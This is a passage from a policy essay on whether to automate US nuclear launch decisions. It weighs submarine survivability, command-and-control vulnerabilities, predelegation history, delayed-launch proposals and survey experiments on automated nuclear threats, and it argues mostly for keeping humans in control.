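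*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper by researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gives a reason to doubt any forecast that long. It argues that AI has broken the link between the pace of science and the pace of defence planning. The US Navy began building its next missile submarine, the Columbia class, in 2020 and expects to use it until late in the century. Yet AI can speed up research by decades. At the earlier rate of progress, predictions of protein shapes would not have reached until the 2070s the accuracy that AI achieved in the early 2020s. The paper lists finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems that large numbers of AI agents could work on, because proposed solutions are easy to check. The researchers knew of no AI breakthrough that undermined American military superiority, but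 they warned that a country that had made one would keep it secret.

This is a good objection to Sanchez's "decades" but a weaker one to his judgement of the present. A program can quickly check a new algorithm against recordings, but finding out whether the algorithm detects a very quiet American submarine in deep water requires a very quiet submarine or good recordings of one. Somebody also has to build and maintain the sensors, and AI has sped up discovery more than shipbuilding. Other countries would probably notice tens of thousands of new sensors. A method that works with satellites or seabed equipment already in place would be more dangerous, because an enemy could start using it without anyone seeing a change.

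Even then, Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate rather than launching faster, so that a single discovery could not defeat them all. They admit that these preparations could start an arms race.

### Two rivals, and the claim that survival is not enough

The United States now has to deter China as well as Russia. A congressional commission warned about this in 2023, the Congressional Research Service notes, and Kadlec wants a force that could inflict unacceptable damage on both under any circumstances. If deterring each rival takes 100 warheads on target, deterring both takes 200. The 658 warheads in the earlier table are more than three times that number, and the submarines alone would deliver 576. The margin is smaller than against one rival but still large.

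The US ballistic missile submarine force may shrink. Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, calculates that switching to 12 Columbia-class submarines with 16 launch tubes each will cut the number of tubes from 336 to 192, or 43%. But the Navy has already taken four tubes on each current submarine out of use, so the cut from today's 280 working tubes is 31%. The Navy could compensate by putting more warheads on each missile, since each can carry eight and no treaty now limits the total. Seven of the new submarines at sea with full loads would carry 896 warheads, compared with 720 on eight submarines today. However, an enemy would have one fewer submarine to find, and each one lost would take 128 warheads with it instead of 90.

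Howard, a naval officer, does not doubt that the new submarines will be quiet enough, but she wants more of them, with more missile tubes. That is a reasonable response to having two rivals. Launching faster is not a substitute, because a president who fires every silo missile at Russia within minutes has none left to deter China.

Other writers argue that deterrence requires more than the ability to retaliate. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) distinguishes a minimal force built around a survivable second strike from one with enough depth to stay credible when several crises happen at once. Kadlec wants more weapons for limited regional use, including a submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile expected to enter service in the early 2030s. An enemy considering a strike on an American base with one small nuclear weapon might doubt that the president would respond by destroying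 its cities.

That doubt may be justified, and no number of surviving warheads would remove it. But it is a reason to have more kinds of weapons, and hardly justifies giving the president less time to decide. After a limited attack, most American forces would be intact, and the president would need to work out what the enemy intended before choosing a reply. Automating that choice would make a proportionate response harder.

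Damage limitation is the only goal in this group for which a delay of minutes matters. Kroenig (2018) argues that land-based missiles help to limit the damage the United States and its allies would suffer in a war, and that giving them up could lead more than 30 allies to question American protection. Limiting damage this way means destroying an enemy's remaining missiles before launch, but Russia could launch them in the half-hour that American silo missiles take to arrive. A fast reply would therefore help only against weapons that Russia was slow to fire. A force built for this purpose would also look to Russia much like one built to strike first.

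### How far survivability would have to fall

The 53% threshold calculated earlier ignored the silos and assumed a single rival. The table gives the threshold for each combination of silos and rivals, using the same eight submarines. If each submarine's chance of being destroyed reaches the threshold, the United States can no longer be 95% sure of having enough weapons left to put 100 warheads on target against each rival.

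| | 102 silo missiles survive | No silo missiles survive |
|---|---|---|
| **One rival** | 69% | 53% |
| **Two rivals** | 53% | 40% |

Even in the worst case, an enemy would need a 40% chance of destroying each American submarine at sea, and would have to attack them all at about the same time. No public evidence suggests that Russia or China is close to that. This assessment is most likely to be wrong if a secret method exposes all the submarines together, a case the table does not cover.

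Past these thresholds, speed would begin to matter because it could save the silo missiles. If all 400 left before the attack landed, about 320 warheads would reach their targets instead of 82. That would be enough for two rivals even if every submarine had been lost. Montoya and Kemp accept this and say the United States could return to launch under attack if its submarines and silos both became vulnerable.

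But a president can already order such a launch. Automating how the order is sent and the missiles are fired would add at most three minutes to the 17 or fewer the president has to decide. Automating the decision itself would help only if the president could not be found or could not decide in that time. The other remedies would still be available. Keeping ten submarines at sea instead of eight would raise the 53% threshold to about 61%, and putting bombers on alert would add weapons that an enemy could not destroy just by finding submarines.

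## Testing whether a launch order would still get through

An enemy that cannot find American submarines might attack the people who give the launch order or the communication links that carry it. This is a better argument for automation than the worry about silo missiles, because it holds even if the submarines cannot be found. Lowther began relying on this argument in October 2019. The National Interest's *Would America Survive a Nuclear First Strike?* (2024) reports a similar warning from Don Bacon, a congressman and retired Air Force general, and argues that an arsenal of any size is useless if nobody survives to fire it.

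Some advocates of a much smaller arsenal share this worry. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2024) would retire the silo missiles and cancel most planned weapons, but make repairing the "vulnerable" command system the first priority of nuclear modernisation.

A launch order gets through if someone with authority survives and decides to launch, and at least one path carries the decision to the weapons. If *D* is the chance of the first and *T* the chance of the second, the chance that the order arrives is *D* × *T*. With invented figures of 60% for *D* and 75% for *T*, that is 45%. Automating the decision can raise only *D*, and automating the transmission can raise only *T*.

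### How an attack could silence the submarines

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists by a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, examines each link in the American command system. A decapitation attack would probably begin with missiles fired at the White House and the Pentagon from close to the coast, because a short flight leaves the least time to decide or escape. More missiles would then target the backup command centres and the airfields that command aircraft use. Meanwhile, the attacker would use hacking and anti-satellite weapons to try to blind the warning system and cut communications.

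The fixed command centres are the easiest targets because their locations are public and many cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs. Raven Rock, the Pentagon's backup in Pennsylvania, and Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado are underground, but Hays thinks modern earth-penetrating weapons threaten even Cheyenne Mountain. He also points out that the military has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. Infrared satellites would still detect a missile from that direction, but the president might have no radar to confirm it.

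Satellites are the next weak link, because the current system depends on a few large ones. John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called the warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". In response, the Pentagon is adding many small satellites in low orbit. General Stephen Whiting said these had made the system more resilient at a March 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, published as *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026). He also said that Russia has reportedly developed a nuclear anti-satellite weapon but has not yet placed it in orbit, and that its explosion would endanger every country's satellites in low orbit. The small satellites are thus a poor defence against a nuclear explosion in orbit, though they protect the system well against weapons that destroy satellites one at a time.

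Admiral Richard Correll, who runs Strategic Command, told the same hearing that he had deliberately put cyberattack first in his list of five threats. Hays explains that older analogue equipment resists some kinds of hacking, and that the risk grows where engineers connect it to new digital systems. A cyberattack could block a launch order, but it could also create a false warning that prompts one.

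To benefit from all this, an attacker would have to keep launch orders from reaching the submarines for as long as they stayed at sea, because submarines that receive an order a day late can still destroy the attacker's cities. The United States has a time limit too, because command aircraft run short of fuel and damaged ground stations may not recover. Lowther reasonably fears that the surviving links will fail before the president decides, but they would probably last for hours. A person can decide in that time, so a machine that decides in seconds is much faster than necessary.

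Secure command would also give an American president less reason to launch hastily. Perimeter may have the same effect on Russian leaders. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, lists the possible loss of command as one reason a president might want to fire promptly.

### Aircraft that can take over from Washington

Two types of aircraft provide most of the American backup. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, can carry the president and the defence secretary and is hardened against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The smaller E-6B serves as an airborne command post, carrying a general or admiral with a staff of about 20, and can launch the silo missiles by radio. It also relays orders to submarines, trailing a very long wire antenna to transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so the submarines can receive an order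 without surfacing.

These aircraft protect against the loss of every fixed centre and every satellite, but they are large and few, and they depend on runways, tankers and safe airspace. The United States no longer keeps a command post in the air around the clock, which Bacon sees as a serious gap. An aircraft still on the runway when the first missile lands is no use. Flying the command post continuously again, at least during crises, would close most of that gap without changing who decides whether to launch. Hays also describes proposals for smaller, stealthier aircraft and drones, but he repeats a 2008 Pentagon task force's warning that switching to them could leave gaps in coverage.

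It is unclear how much the officer aboard may decide. Hays writes that if the ground centres fail, classified procedures authorize the officer to direct nuclear operations. If those procedures allow a launch without a president or successor, they amount to advance delegation, which Knight-Boyle believes formally ended in 1992. If they only allow the officer to pass on a successor's order, the aircraft raises *T* but does little to raise *D*.

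### Successors and officers with advance authority

The simplest way to raise *D* is to make sure that someone who can lawfully become president survives, reaches a command post and can prove their identity. Governments have often neglected this. Early in the Kennedy administration, according to Arms Control Today (2025), military aides sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a satchel for use if something happened to the president, and Johnson sent it back. He later suggested that having an aide with a satchel nearby disconcerted him. Under President Carter, surprise drills to evacuate the White House exposed further weaknesses.

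If each of five successors had an independent 50% chance of surviving an attack and getting a launch order through, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 97%. But the chances are not independent if all five work in Washington, where one attack could kill them all. Keeping one or two elsewhere during a crisis, with codes and a trained aide, would help more than adding successors.

Advance delegation allows military officers to decide on nuclear use as well. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) is the fullest published record of the original American system. President Eisenhower first delegated authority for air defence in the mid-1950s, then extended it to the commanders of the bomber force and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. They could use nuclear weapons if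 an attack was under way and they could not reach the president in time. Their authority lasted only until they could contact the president or a lawful successor.

*Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, sets two conditions for the bomber force. Approved procedures must have confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States, and the commander must be unable to communicate with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. Censors have removed the passage on what the commander may then do. Together with the president's prior authorisation, these conditions closely resemble those for Russia's reserve command post, though in the American version a general, not equipment, had to judge whether they held. A companion order, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*,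 also told the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

Eisenhower worried that officers might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them. Even so, the instructions did more than guard against decapitation, because they also allowed a nuclear response to a large conventional assault on American forces abroad. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) cites Blair's finding that some form of delegation lasted at least through the late 1980s.

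If the instructions were meant to deter decapitation, keeping them secret was a mistake. An enemy who believes that killing the president will prevent retaliation is not deterred by a secret arrangement. Soviet planners may have guessed that the instructions existed, but the first published reference to them dates from the early 1980s. A government could announce that officers hold such authority without naming the officers.

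Delegation is also hard to take back once it involves launch codes. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how a president who orders a limited nuclear strike might also release a universal unlock code, fearing a loss of communications. The code would let crews fire all their missiles. Command posts could then order more strikes without further proof of the president's approval, and a submarine crew that had lost contact could launch on its own. If the president wanted to stop, installing new codes at a missile base would take about a day, and submarines might need days or weeks just to return to port, during which only discipline would prevent an unauthorised launch.

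### Sealed letters and radio rockets

Britain avoids the transmission problem by putting the order aboard its missile submarines before a war, where a decapitation attack cannot intercept it. Each prime minister writes "letters of last resort" telling the submarines' captains what to do if they lose all communications, a task that was among Keir Starmer's first in July 2024. The prime minister has to decide without knowing who might attack or why, and a captain has to infer from silence that the country has fallen. If the captain is wrong, nobody can correct the mistake, because the letter applies only when communications have failed.

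Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry such letters. O'Brien's proposal for sealed orders would bring the United States close to the British system. American crews currently need a code from outside to fire, so a usable letter would have to come with that code. Every submarine crew would then hold the means to launch throughout its patrol, in peacetime as well as war.

The United States once had radio rockets similar to Perimeter's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)* dates the first operational rockets to July 1963, at three sites in Nebraska. The Air Force later put radio transmitters in place of the warheads on ten silo missiles in Missouri. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System*, the transmitters could broadcast a recorded attack order for up to 30 minutes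 to bombers and ground forces within line of sight. The Air Force retired the system in 1991, as new satellite links replaced it.

Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* notes that the transmitters began broadcasting automatically after separating from the missile. Only the broadcast was automated. People recorded the order and launched the rocket, and other people received the order and decided whether it was valid. Perimeter's signal, by contrast, fires silo missiles directly. The American rockets show that a state can build a transmitter to outlast its command centres and still leave the decision to people.

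Reviving the old systems unchanged would not solve today's problem, because they used ultra-high-frequency radio, which does not reach submerged submarines, and submarines carry most of the warheads that would survive. To reach them, a modern version would have to relay the order at very low frequency, perhaps through dispersed drones. It could still reach bombers and silo crews if the satellites were gone.

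### Winnefeld's delayed response

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, has proposed a policy he calls "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). On receiving an uncertain warning, the president could order a retaliation that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any silo missiles that survived. The order could be carried out even if the president died minutes after giving it.

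If the warning was false, the command system would still be intact and the president could cancel the order. If the warning was real and the president was dead, the forces would carry out the order. A president who survived a real attack could change the targets once it was clearer what had happened. Winnefeld would keep the option of launching at once when the president was certain.

The main benefit is that a president would no longer have to choose between firing on doubtful data and perhaps never firing at all. Winnefeld, who has watched many exercises, thinks uncertainty in those minutes is very likely. His proposal also raises *D* without giving any officer or machine the power to start a war, because nothing happens unless the president orders it first.

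Winnefeld considers the remaining risk tiny. A mistaken launch would require a false warning, a presidential order, and then either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the loss of the president with no successor at hand. This argument is convincing if these events are independent. But Winnefeld mentions that a cyberattack could cause the false warning, and an attacker who could do that might also block the cancellation. In a conventional war, damaged communications could make a false alarm more likely and a cancellation harder to send.

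Cancelling a launch order is also harder than sending one. To deter one rival, the order has to reach at least two of eight submarines, which is practically certain if each has a 90% chance of receiving it. A cancellation has to reach all eight, and with the same 90% chance for each, it would do so only 43% of the time. At 99% the figure rises to 92%, and at 99.9% to just over 99%. Repeated broadcasts over several hours would help, especially after a false alarm that had damaged nothing. Asking crews to acknowledge the message would help more, but a submarine that transmits may reveal its position.

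Presidents might also use the delayed order more readily because it seems reversible. Suppose a serious false alarm reaches the president once in 20 years. A president who could only launch or wait might launch wrongly in 5% of such alarms, or once in 400 years. With Winnefeld's option, the president might give the delayed order in half of them and never order an immediate launch. If cancellation failed 1% of the time, there would be one wrongful launch in 4,000 years. If it failed 10% of the time, there would be one in 400 years, the same rate as without the option.

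Winnefeld's scheme differs from "Dead Hand", as he insists, because the president makes the decision. But it resembles the early plan for Perimeter, which Soviet officials rejected because they feared nobody could stop the launch. One improvement, suggested by the arrangement the Soviet Union adopted instead, would be to make the delayed order valid only after nuclear explosions are confirmed. An officer in an airborne command post could confirm them, but the order would then depend on that officer's survival.

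### Comparing the human options with an automatic system

The table compares these measures with a launch decision made in automatic mode. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Option | Chance the order arrives | Chance of wrongful launch | Ability to stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and relay aircraft | Good if they take off in time | Low | Until missiles leave | Billions of dollars |
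| Dispersed successors | Only as good as the links | Low | Until missiles leave | Small |
| Advance delegation | Better, as more people can decide | Moderate, higher once codes are out | Only if leaders can reach the officers | Small |
| Letters of last resort | Near certain on surviving submarines | Moderate, if a captain misreads silence | Almost none once contact fails | Very small |
| Radio rockets | Good for silos and bombers, poor for submarines | Low | Until missiles leave | Hundreds of millions |
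| Winnefeld's delayed order | Good if the president acts before dying | Low if cancellation works | For a few hours | Small |
| Automatic decision | Only as good as its sensors and links | Highest in a confused crisis | Only if someone can switch it off in time | Unknown, in addition to the links |

Nobody outside the government can put reliable numbers in the first column, and those inside may not do much better. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, warns that Strategic Command's methods for estimating the reliability of its command procedures may give commanders false confidence. (Hayes, who analyses Strategic Command's internal documents, is a different writer from Hays.)

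An automatic decision system would not avoid the cost of communications, because a computer's order has to travel over the same links as a president's. The Air Force has awarded a $13 billion contract to replace the E-4B, and the first two satellites of the next strategic communications system will cost $2.8 billion. *Product center finishes $250 million comm program* (Fox, 2005) reported that new receivers for 50 missile launch centres took more than seven years and cost over $250 million, or about $5 million per centre.

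Advocates who compare automation with a neglected command system make it look much better than it is. In the opening example, where the order had a 45% chance of getting through, a perfect automatic decision would raise *D* to 100% and the overall chance to 75%. Better aircraft and links, together with dispersed successors or delegated officers, might instead raise both *D* and *T* to 95%, for an overall chance of about 90%. Automating the decision as well would then raise it to 95%. Under the earlier test, with a 1% yearly chance that the rival would attack if sure of no reply, that last gain would justify at most one added accident in about 2,100 years. The gain from 45% to 75% would have seemed to justify one in about 330 years.

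### Carrying an order and making one

Shanahan separates nuclear command, the authority to decide, from the communications and equipment that carry the decision out. Most of the weaknesses Hays identifies are in the equipment, where automation can help without affecting the decision. Software could detect jamming, send an order by another route and restore a damaged network faster than operators could. Hays rates this rerouting as a medium risk because it might accidentally bypass people who need to be involved. It would be sensible to let the software transmit a valid order but give it no way to create one.

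Automating the launch decision would be riskier. A cautious system would wait until it detected nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does. The American sensors that detect them are mainly on GPS satellites, and Hays warns that modernisation of these sensors has lagged and that they could become the weak link in space. If an enemy disabled them, O'Brien's objection about missing data would apply.

If an attack killed or cut off everyone with authority to order a launch but left the sensors, the computer and a transmitter working, only an automatic decision could produce the order. Such an attack is possible but hard to carry out. A bunker or aircraft that can protect the machine can usually protect an officer too, and if every surviving transmitter has an authorised officer beside it, the machine adds very little. It would still be useful at unmanned transmitters and at posts whose officers had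 been killed.

An automatic system would also launch if an officer was alive and in contact but refused to give the order. An enemy might hope for such a refusal, since killing millions of people after one's own country is destroyed would save nobody. Automation would remove that hope, but it would also remove the chance that an officer would refuse to launch on a false alarm.

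## Weighing automation used as a threat

A second-strike force deters a leader who can still choose not to attack. It is less effective against one who invades a neighbour, hands the launch decision to a computer and announces that the computer will fire if anyone intervenes. Other states could retaliate afterwards, but they would first have to decide whether defending the neighbour was worth the risk. A state could therefore have enough submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack and still decide not to intervene.

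### Giving up control on purpose

Threats of this kind are normally hard to believe, because carrying one out against a nuclear power would bring ruinous retaliation. A leader who stays in control has a strong reason to back out at the last moment, and the target knows it. Theorists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash.

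In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling borrowed the legal term "last clear chance". Courts may blame an accident on whoever had the last opportunity to avoid it. In a confrontation that both sides want to survive, the side that leaves the last clear chance to its opponent often has the advantage.

A government can threaten an automatic response without a computer. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise if the country was attacked, whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. Some French commentators proposed laws that would put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. A French general, Pierre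 Gallois, thought this a shrewd performance that Washington should learn from. Schelling doubted it, arguing that a government that has to appear responsible cannot keep up a reputation for impulsiveness. He thought the United States was rich enough to find a better method.

All these arrangements still depend on people who might refuse at the last step. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, removed them in a 1960 thought experiment, which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). In the first version, a computer destroys all human life if its sensors register, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. The second version, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", is a tool of coercion. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world at the first violation.

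Kahn offered the machines as near-caricatures and was surprised that people rejected them so unanimously. He thought neither superpower would build one, mainly because both were broadly satisfied with the world as it was and had too much to lose. That reason applies less to a government trying to move a border by force, and even less if it is losing the war.

### Secrecy, bluffing and proof

In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel without the other driver seeing only makes a crash more likely. Likewise, Perimeter could not have won the Soviet Union any concessions while it was secret. The automatic system Belyakov wanted in 1985 would have suited coercion better, since his proposal included notifying the adversary.

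An announcement may not be enough either. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt one. Leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, and they are very unlikely to show an enemy the source code, which might reveal a weakness. If automated threats work, a government can also gain by claiming to have a machine that it never built. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to reach Washington when he boasted about them. Building a real machine with a hidden override would be even more tempting, because the target would think the government had given up control when it had not.

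Schwartz and Horowitz answer that a target need not be certain that the machine is on. Suppose a leader would carry out a threat 10% of the time and a machine would do so 90% of the time. A target who sees only one chance in ten that the machine is on should still put the risk of nuclear use at 18%, nearly double the 10% risk from the leader alone. This is a good point, but the added risk helps a bluffer as much as an honest government, so targets would learn to discount claims that take no effort to make.

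A coercer could try to make its claim of automation believable by testing the system, sending private messages, or making a public announcement that would be embarrassing to go back on. The target would also rely on spies and intercepted communications. It might find the claim more plausible if the coercer's ruler distrusts the army or faces defeat on the battlefield. A test would show that the system works, but the target still could not be sure that it had been left on or that it had no override.

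### The Estonia experiments

No government has openly used automation as a threat in a crisis, so the best evidence comes from surveys. In 2019, Horowitz doubted that a rival's automation would put much pressure on a state with secure forces. He later tested automated threats with Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain, and an earlier version, *Out of the Loop* (2025), gives more of the results.

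The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Respondents read up to three versions of the warning:

- **Ambiguous:** Putin does not mention nuclear weapons, but respondents learn that Russian radars and satellites could detect a violation.
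- **Explicit, under human control:** Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of a violation, and Putin will make the final decision.
- **Explicit and automated:** Putin makes the same threat, but announces that artificial intelligence will launch the weapon if Russia's warning systems detect a violation.

In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

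Everyone in the first public study read the ambiguous warning and then one of the two explicit ones. Merely making the threat explicit had a large effect. The share of respondents who thought Russia was more likely than not to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%.

The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the explicit threat under Putin's control.

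| | First public study | Second public study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
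| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, 20% of respondents who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled threat. Even so, support for crossing it was between 42% and 47% in both groups.

For the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. Doubt about an override may have weakened the threat, but the change could also be due to chance.

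The 12.3-point rise may also be close to the most a coercer could expect from belief in the machine, because respondents had intelligence agencies' assurance that it was on. A person who thought there was only a one-in-four chance that it was on might raise their estimate by about three points.

### Why members of Parliament were readier to back down

The parliamentarians thought nuclear use about equally likely under both explicit threats, yet were less willing to defy the automated one. Someone weighing the stakes against the expected damage should support intervention only if the stakes exceed the chance of nuclear use multiplied by the damage it would do. Raising that chance from 38.5% to 39.1% raises the necessary stakes by less than 2%, which is too little to explain a nine-point fall in support.

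Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. Members may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could reason with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Better intelligence about the machine would weaken the threat if the first explanation is right, but would help much less if the second is, since politicians would mainly be using the machine as an excuse.

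The effect is also small. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people, and the average answer on the seven-point scale moved by only 0.18, about half the 0.39 shift from making the ambiguous threat explicit. If the three outcomes tested were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 6% of the time. The finding justifies concern, but a Russian leader would be reckless to rely on it when planning an invasion.

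The historical record should also discourage states from attempting nuclear coercion. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear threats achieve anything beyond self-defence. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the new position, and sceptics treat the result as a failure of nuclear blackmail. However, no case in that record involved a working automated threat, and automation is meant to supply what those threats lacked. Russia's more recent threats over Ukraine are harder to judge. Russia has not carried them out, but they may have helped keep NATO from intervening directly.

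### Whether automated threats make a public want to arm

In the first public study, the automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending, opposition to nuclear disarmament, or the perception of Russia as threatening, compared with the equally explicit threat under Putin's control. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted all three effects. These results are the most relevant to the dispute over matching, because if a rival's automation created a special demand to respond in kind, some sign of it might have appeared here.

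This is only indirect evidence, because nobody was asked whether Britain should automate its own nuclear forces. A respondent might favour automation without wanting a bigger defence budget, or might want more spent on tanks and nothing automated. Parliamentarians have far more influence over such a decision than the public, but their survey left out spending and disarmament for lack of space. Answers may also have had little room to change, because any explicit nuclear threat left fear of Russia high and support for disarmament low.

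The choice of comparison matters too. Compared with the ambiguous warning, explicit threats did make the public more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to disarm. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders often avoid explicit threats, so the realistic alternative to an automated threat may be an ambiguous one. A real automated threat could therefore set off rearmament, but the survey suggests that people would be reacting mostly to the open threat of nuclear attack and much less to its automation.

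However, Members of Parliament did not see the automated threat as significantly more likely to cause an accident. Politicians who hold that view have one fewer reason to refuse automation at home.

### If both sides automate

A matching system would cancel the rival's advantage only if it did something that existing forces cannot. A country whose submarines can already retaliate after a Russian nuclear strike would gain little from a machine that did the same. The machine could influence only Putin, and only before the Russian system was switched on, because a computer that was already running could not be deterred.

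To counter the threat over Estonia directly, NATO's machine would have to enforce the opposite rule, perhaps by firing if Russian troops refused to leave. Each side would then have promised catastrophe unless the other gave way, and neither leader would have the last clear chance to prevent it. In 1960, Kahn predicted that the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and that both governments would race to publish their rules first. The rules would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side's machine.

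Giving up control works as a threat for the side that does it first, and a state that matches its rival does it second. In a game of chicken, a driver who sees the other throw out their steering wheel and then throws out their own has chosen to crash. The best case for matching is therefore to have a system ready in advance. If NATO had one, a Russian leader might see no advantage in starting the contest, but might instead switch on the Russian system before NATO could switch on its own.

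Suppose, as a hypothetical, that in one tense week each side has a 10% chance of crossing the other's line by mistake. Leaders would respond with nuclear weapons one time in ten, while an automated system would always do so. The chance of nuclear use that week is about 2% if leaders on both sides keep control, about 11% if only the rival automates, and 19% if both do. Matching the rival therefore adds eight percentage points, so it would have to cut the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack that week by at least as much.

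States can hand the last clear chance to avoid disaster back to an opponent without automating their forces. Schelling's example is the American garrison in West Berlin. Its 7,000 soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have guaranteed that the fighting did not end with the loss of the city, so Soviet leaders could have taken it only by knowingly choosing a wider war. Britain leads the NATO force in Estonia, and its troops there could serve the same purpose before Russia switched on any automated system.

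This also answers much of Jervis's worry that a failure to respond would look weak. Troops are visible and hard to fake, and they leave a president time to think about nuclear weapons. They don't guarantee deterrence, and the survey scenario assumes that Russia has invaded anyway. At that point the troops can no longer deter the invasion, but their presence would make it harder for Britain to stand aside.

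A target could also look for gaps in the machine's rule. A computer needs a definite trigger, which in the scenario is a missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, so NATO might be able to send ground reinforcements or supplies without setting it off. But the public may not welcome even that, since explicit threats in the first study reduced support for military action that did not literally violate Putin's warning.

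### Testing the proposed responses

In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen their second-strike forces, which they call the surest way to avoid being caught by an automated threat. They reason that states fearing decapitation are the most tempted to automate. This advice is sensible for a state considering automation for its own protection, but it does not stop a rival from using automation to coerce. More American submarines would not make Russian leaders feel safer from decapitation, and British respondents moved towards backing down even though Britain has its own nuclear weapons. Strong second-strike forces give a rival's leader a reason not to turn on an automated system, and a state that has them does not need to fire quickly. But once the rival's system is running, that state must still decide whether Estonia is worth the risk.

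They also suggest that governments declare in advance that they will penalise any state found to be building an automated launch system, for example with economic sanctions. A system meant for coercion should be easy to find, because its owner has to advertise it. But by the time the owner does so, it may already have invaded a neighbour, and more sanctions would hardly matter. The warning would be most useful in peacetime, when evidence of the system is hardest to get.

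A treaty against automated launch has a similar strength and weakness. It would work better against blackmail than against secret defensive systems. Schwartz and Horowitz want it to be legally binding and written into each country's domestic law, but they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. A signatory could secretly build a backup for use after a decapitation strike, but it could not threaten others with automated launch without revealing that it had broken the treaty. Russia would also have to sign, and unlike the United States, Britain, France and China, it has made no public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons.

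The 2025 version of the paper suggests that target states could declare in advance that they will not back down, an idea the experiments did not test. A declaration made before a crisis might persuade a rival not to start one, but one made after the rival has turned on its machine would mostly make a collision more likely.

NATO could hold war games about automated threats, another of the August recommendations, without anyone else's agreement. Players could work out which military moves would not trigger a machine and what evidence would show that it was switched on. They could also practise explaining the threat to voters, which would matter a lot if members of Parliament were looking for an excuse to back down.

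Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to automate their own launch decisions, because of the risks of malfunction, hacking, escalation and misplaced trust in computers. Their conclusion would hold even for a flawless system, because if NATO switched one on after Russia had switched on its own, it would carry out a threat made too late to influence anyone.

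## Pricing the risk of accidental war

No launch system is flawless, so a state that automates to match its rival adds some risk of starting a war by mistake. Under the earlier test for matching, a state that already has a 95% chance of retaliating could accept at most one such war in 2,500 years. Nobody has published an accident rate for an automatic launch system, and no country is known to have left one switched on. The nearest evidence is the history of false alarms. People kept the known ones from escalating, and historians know enough about the causes to judge whether a machine would have done the same.

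### What stopped the false alarms

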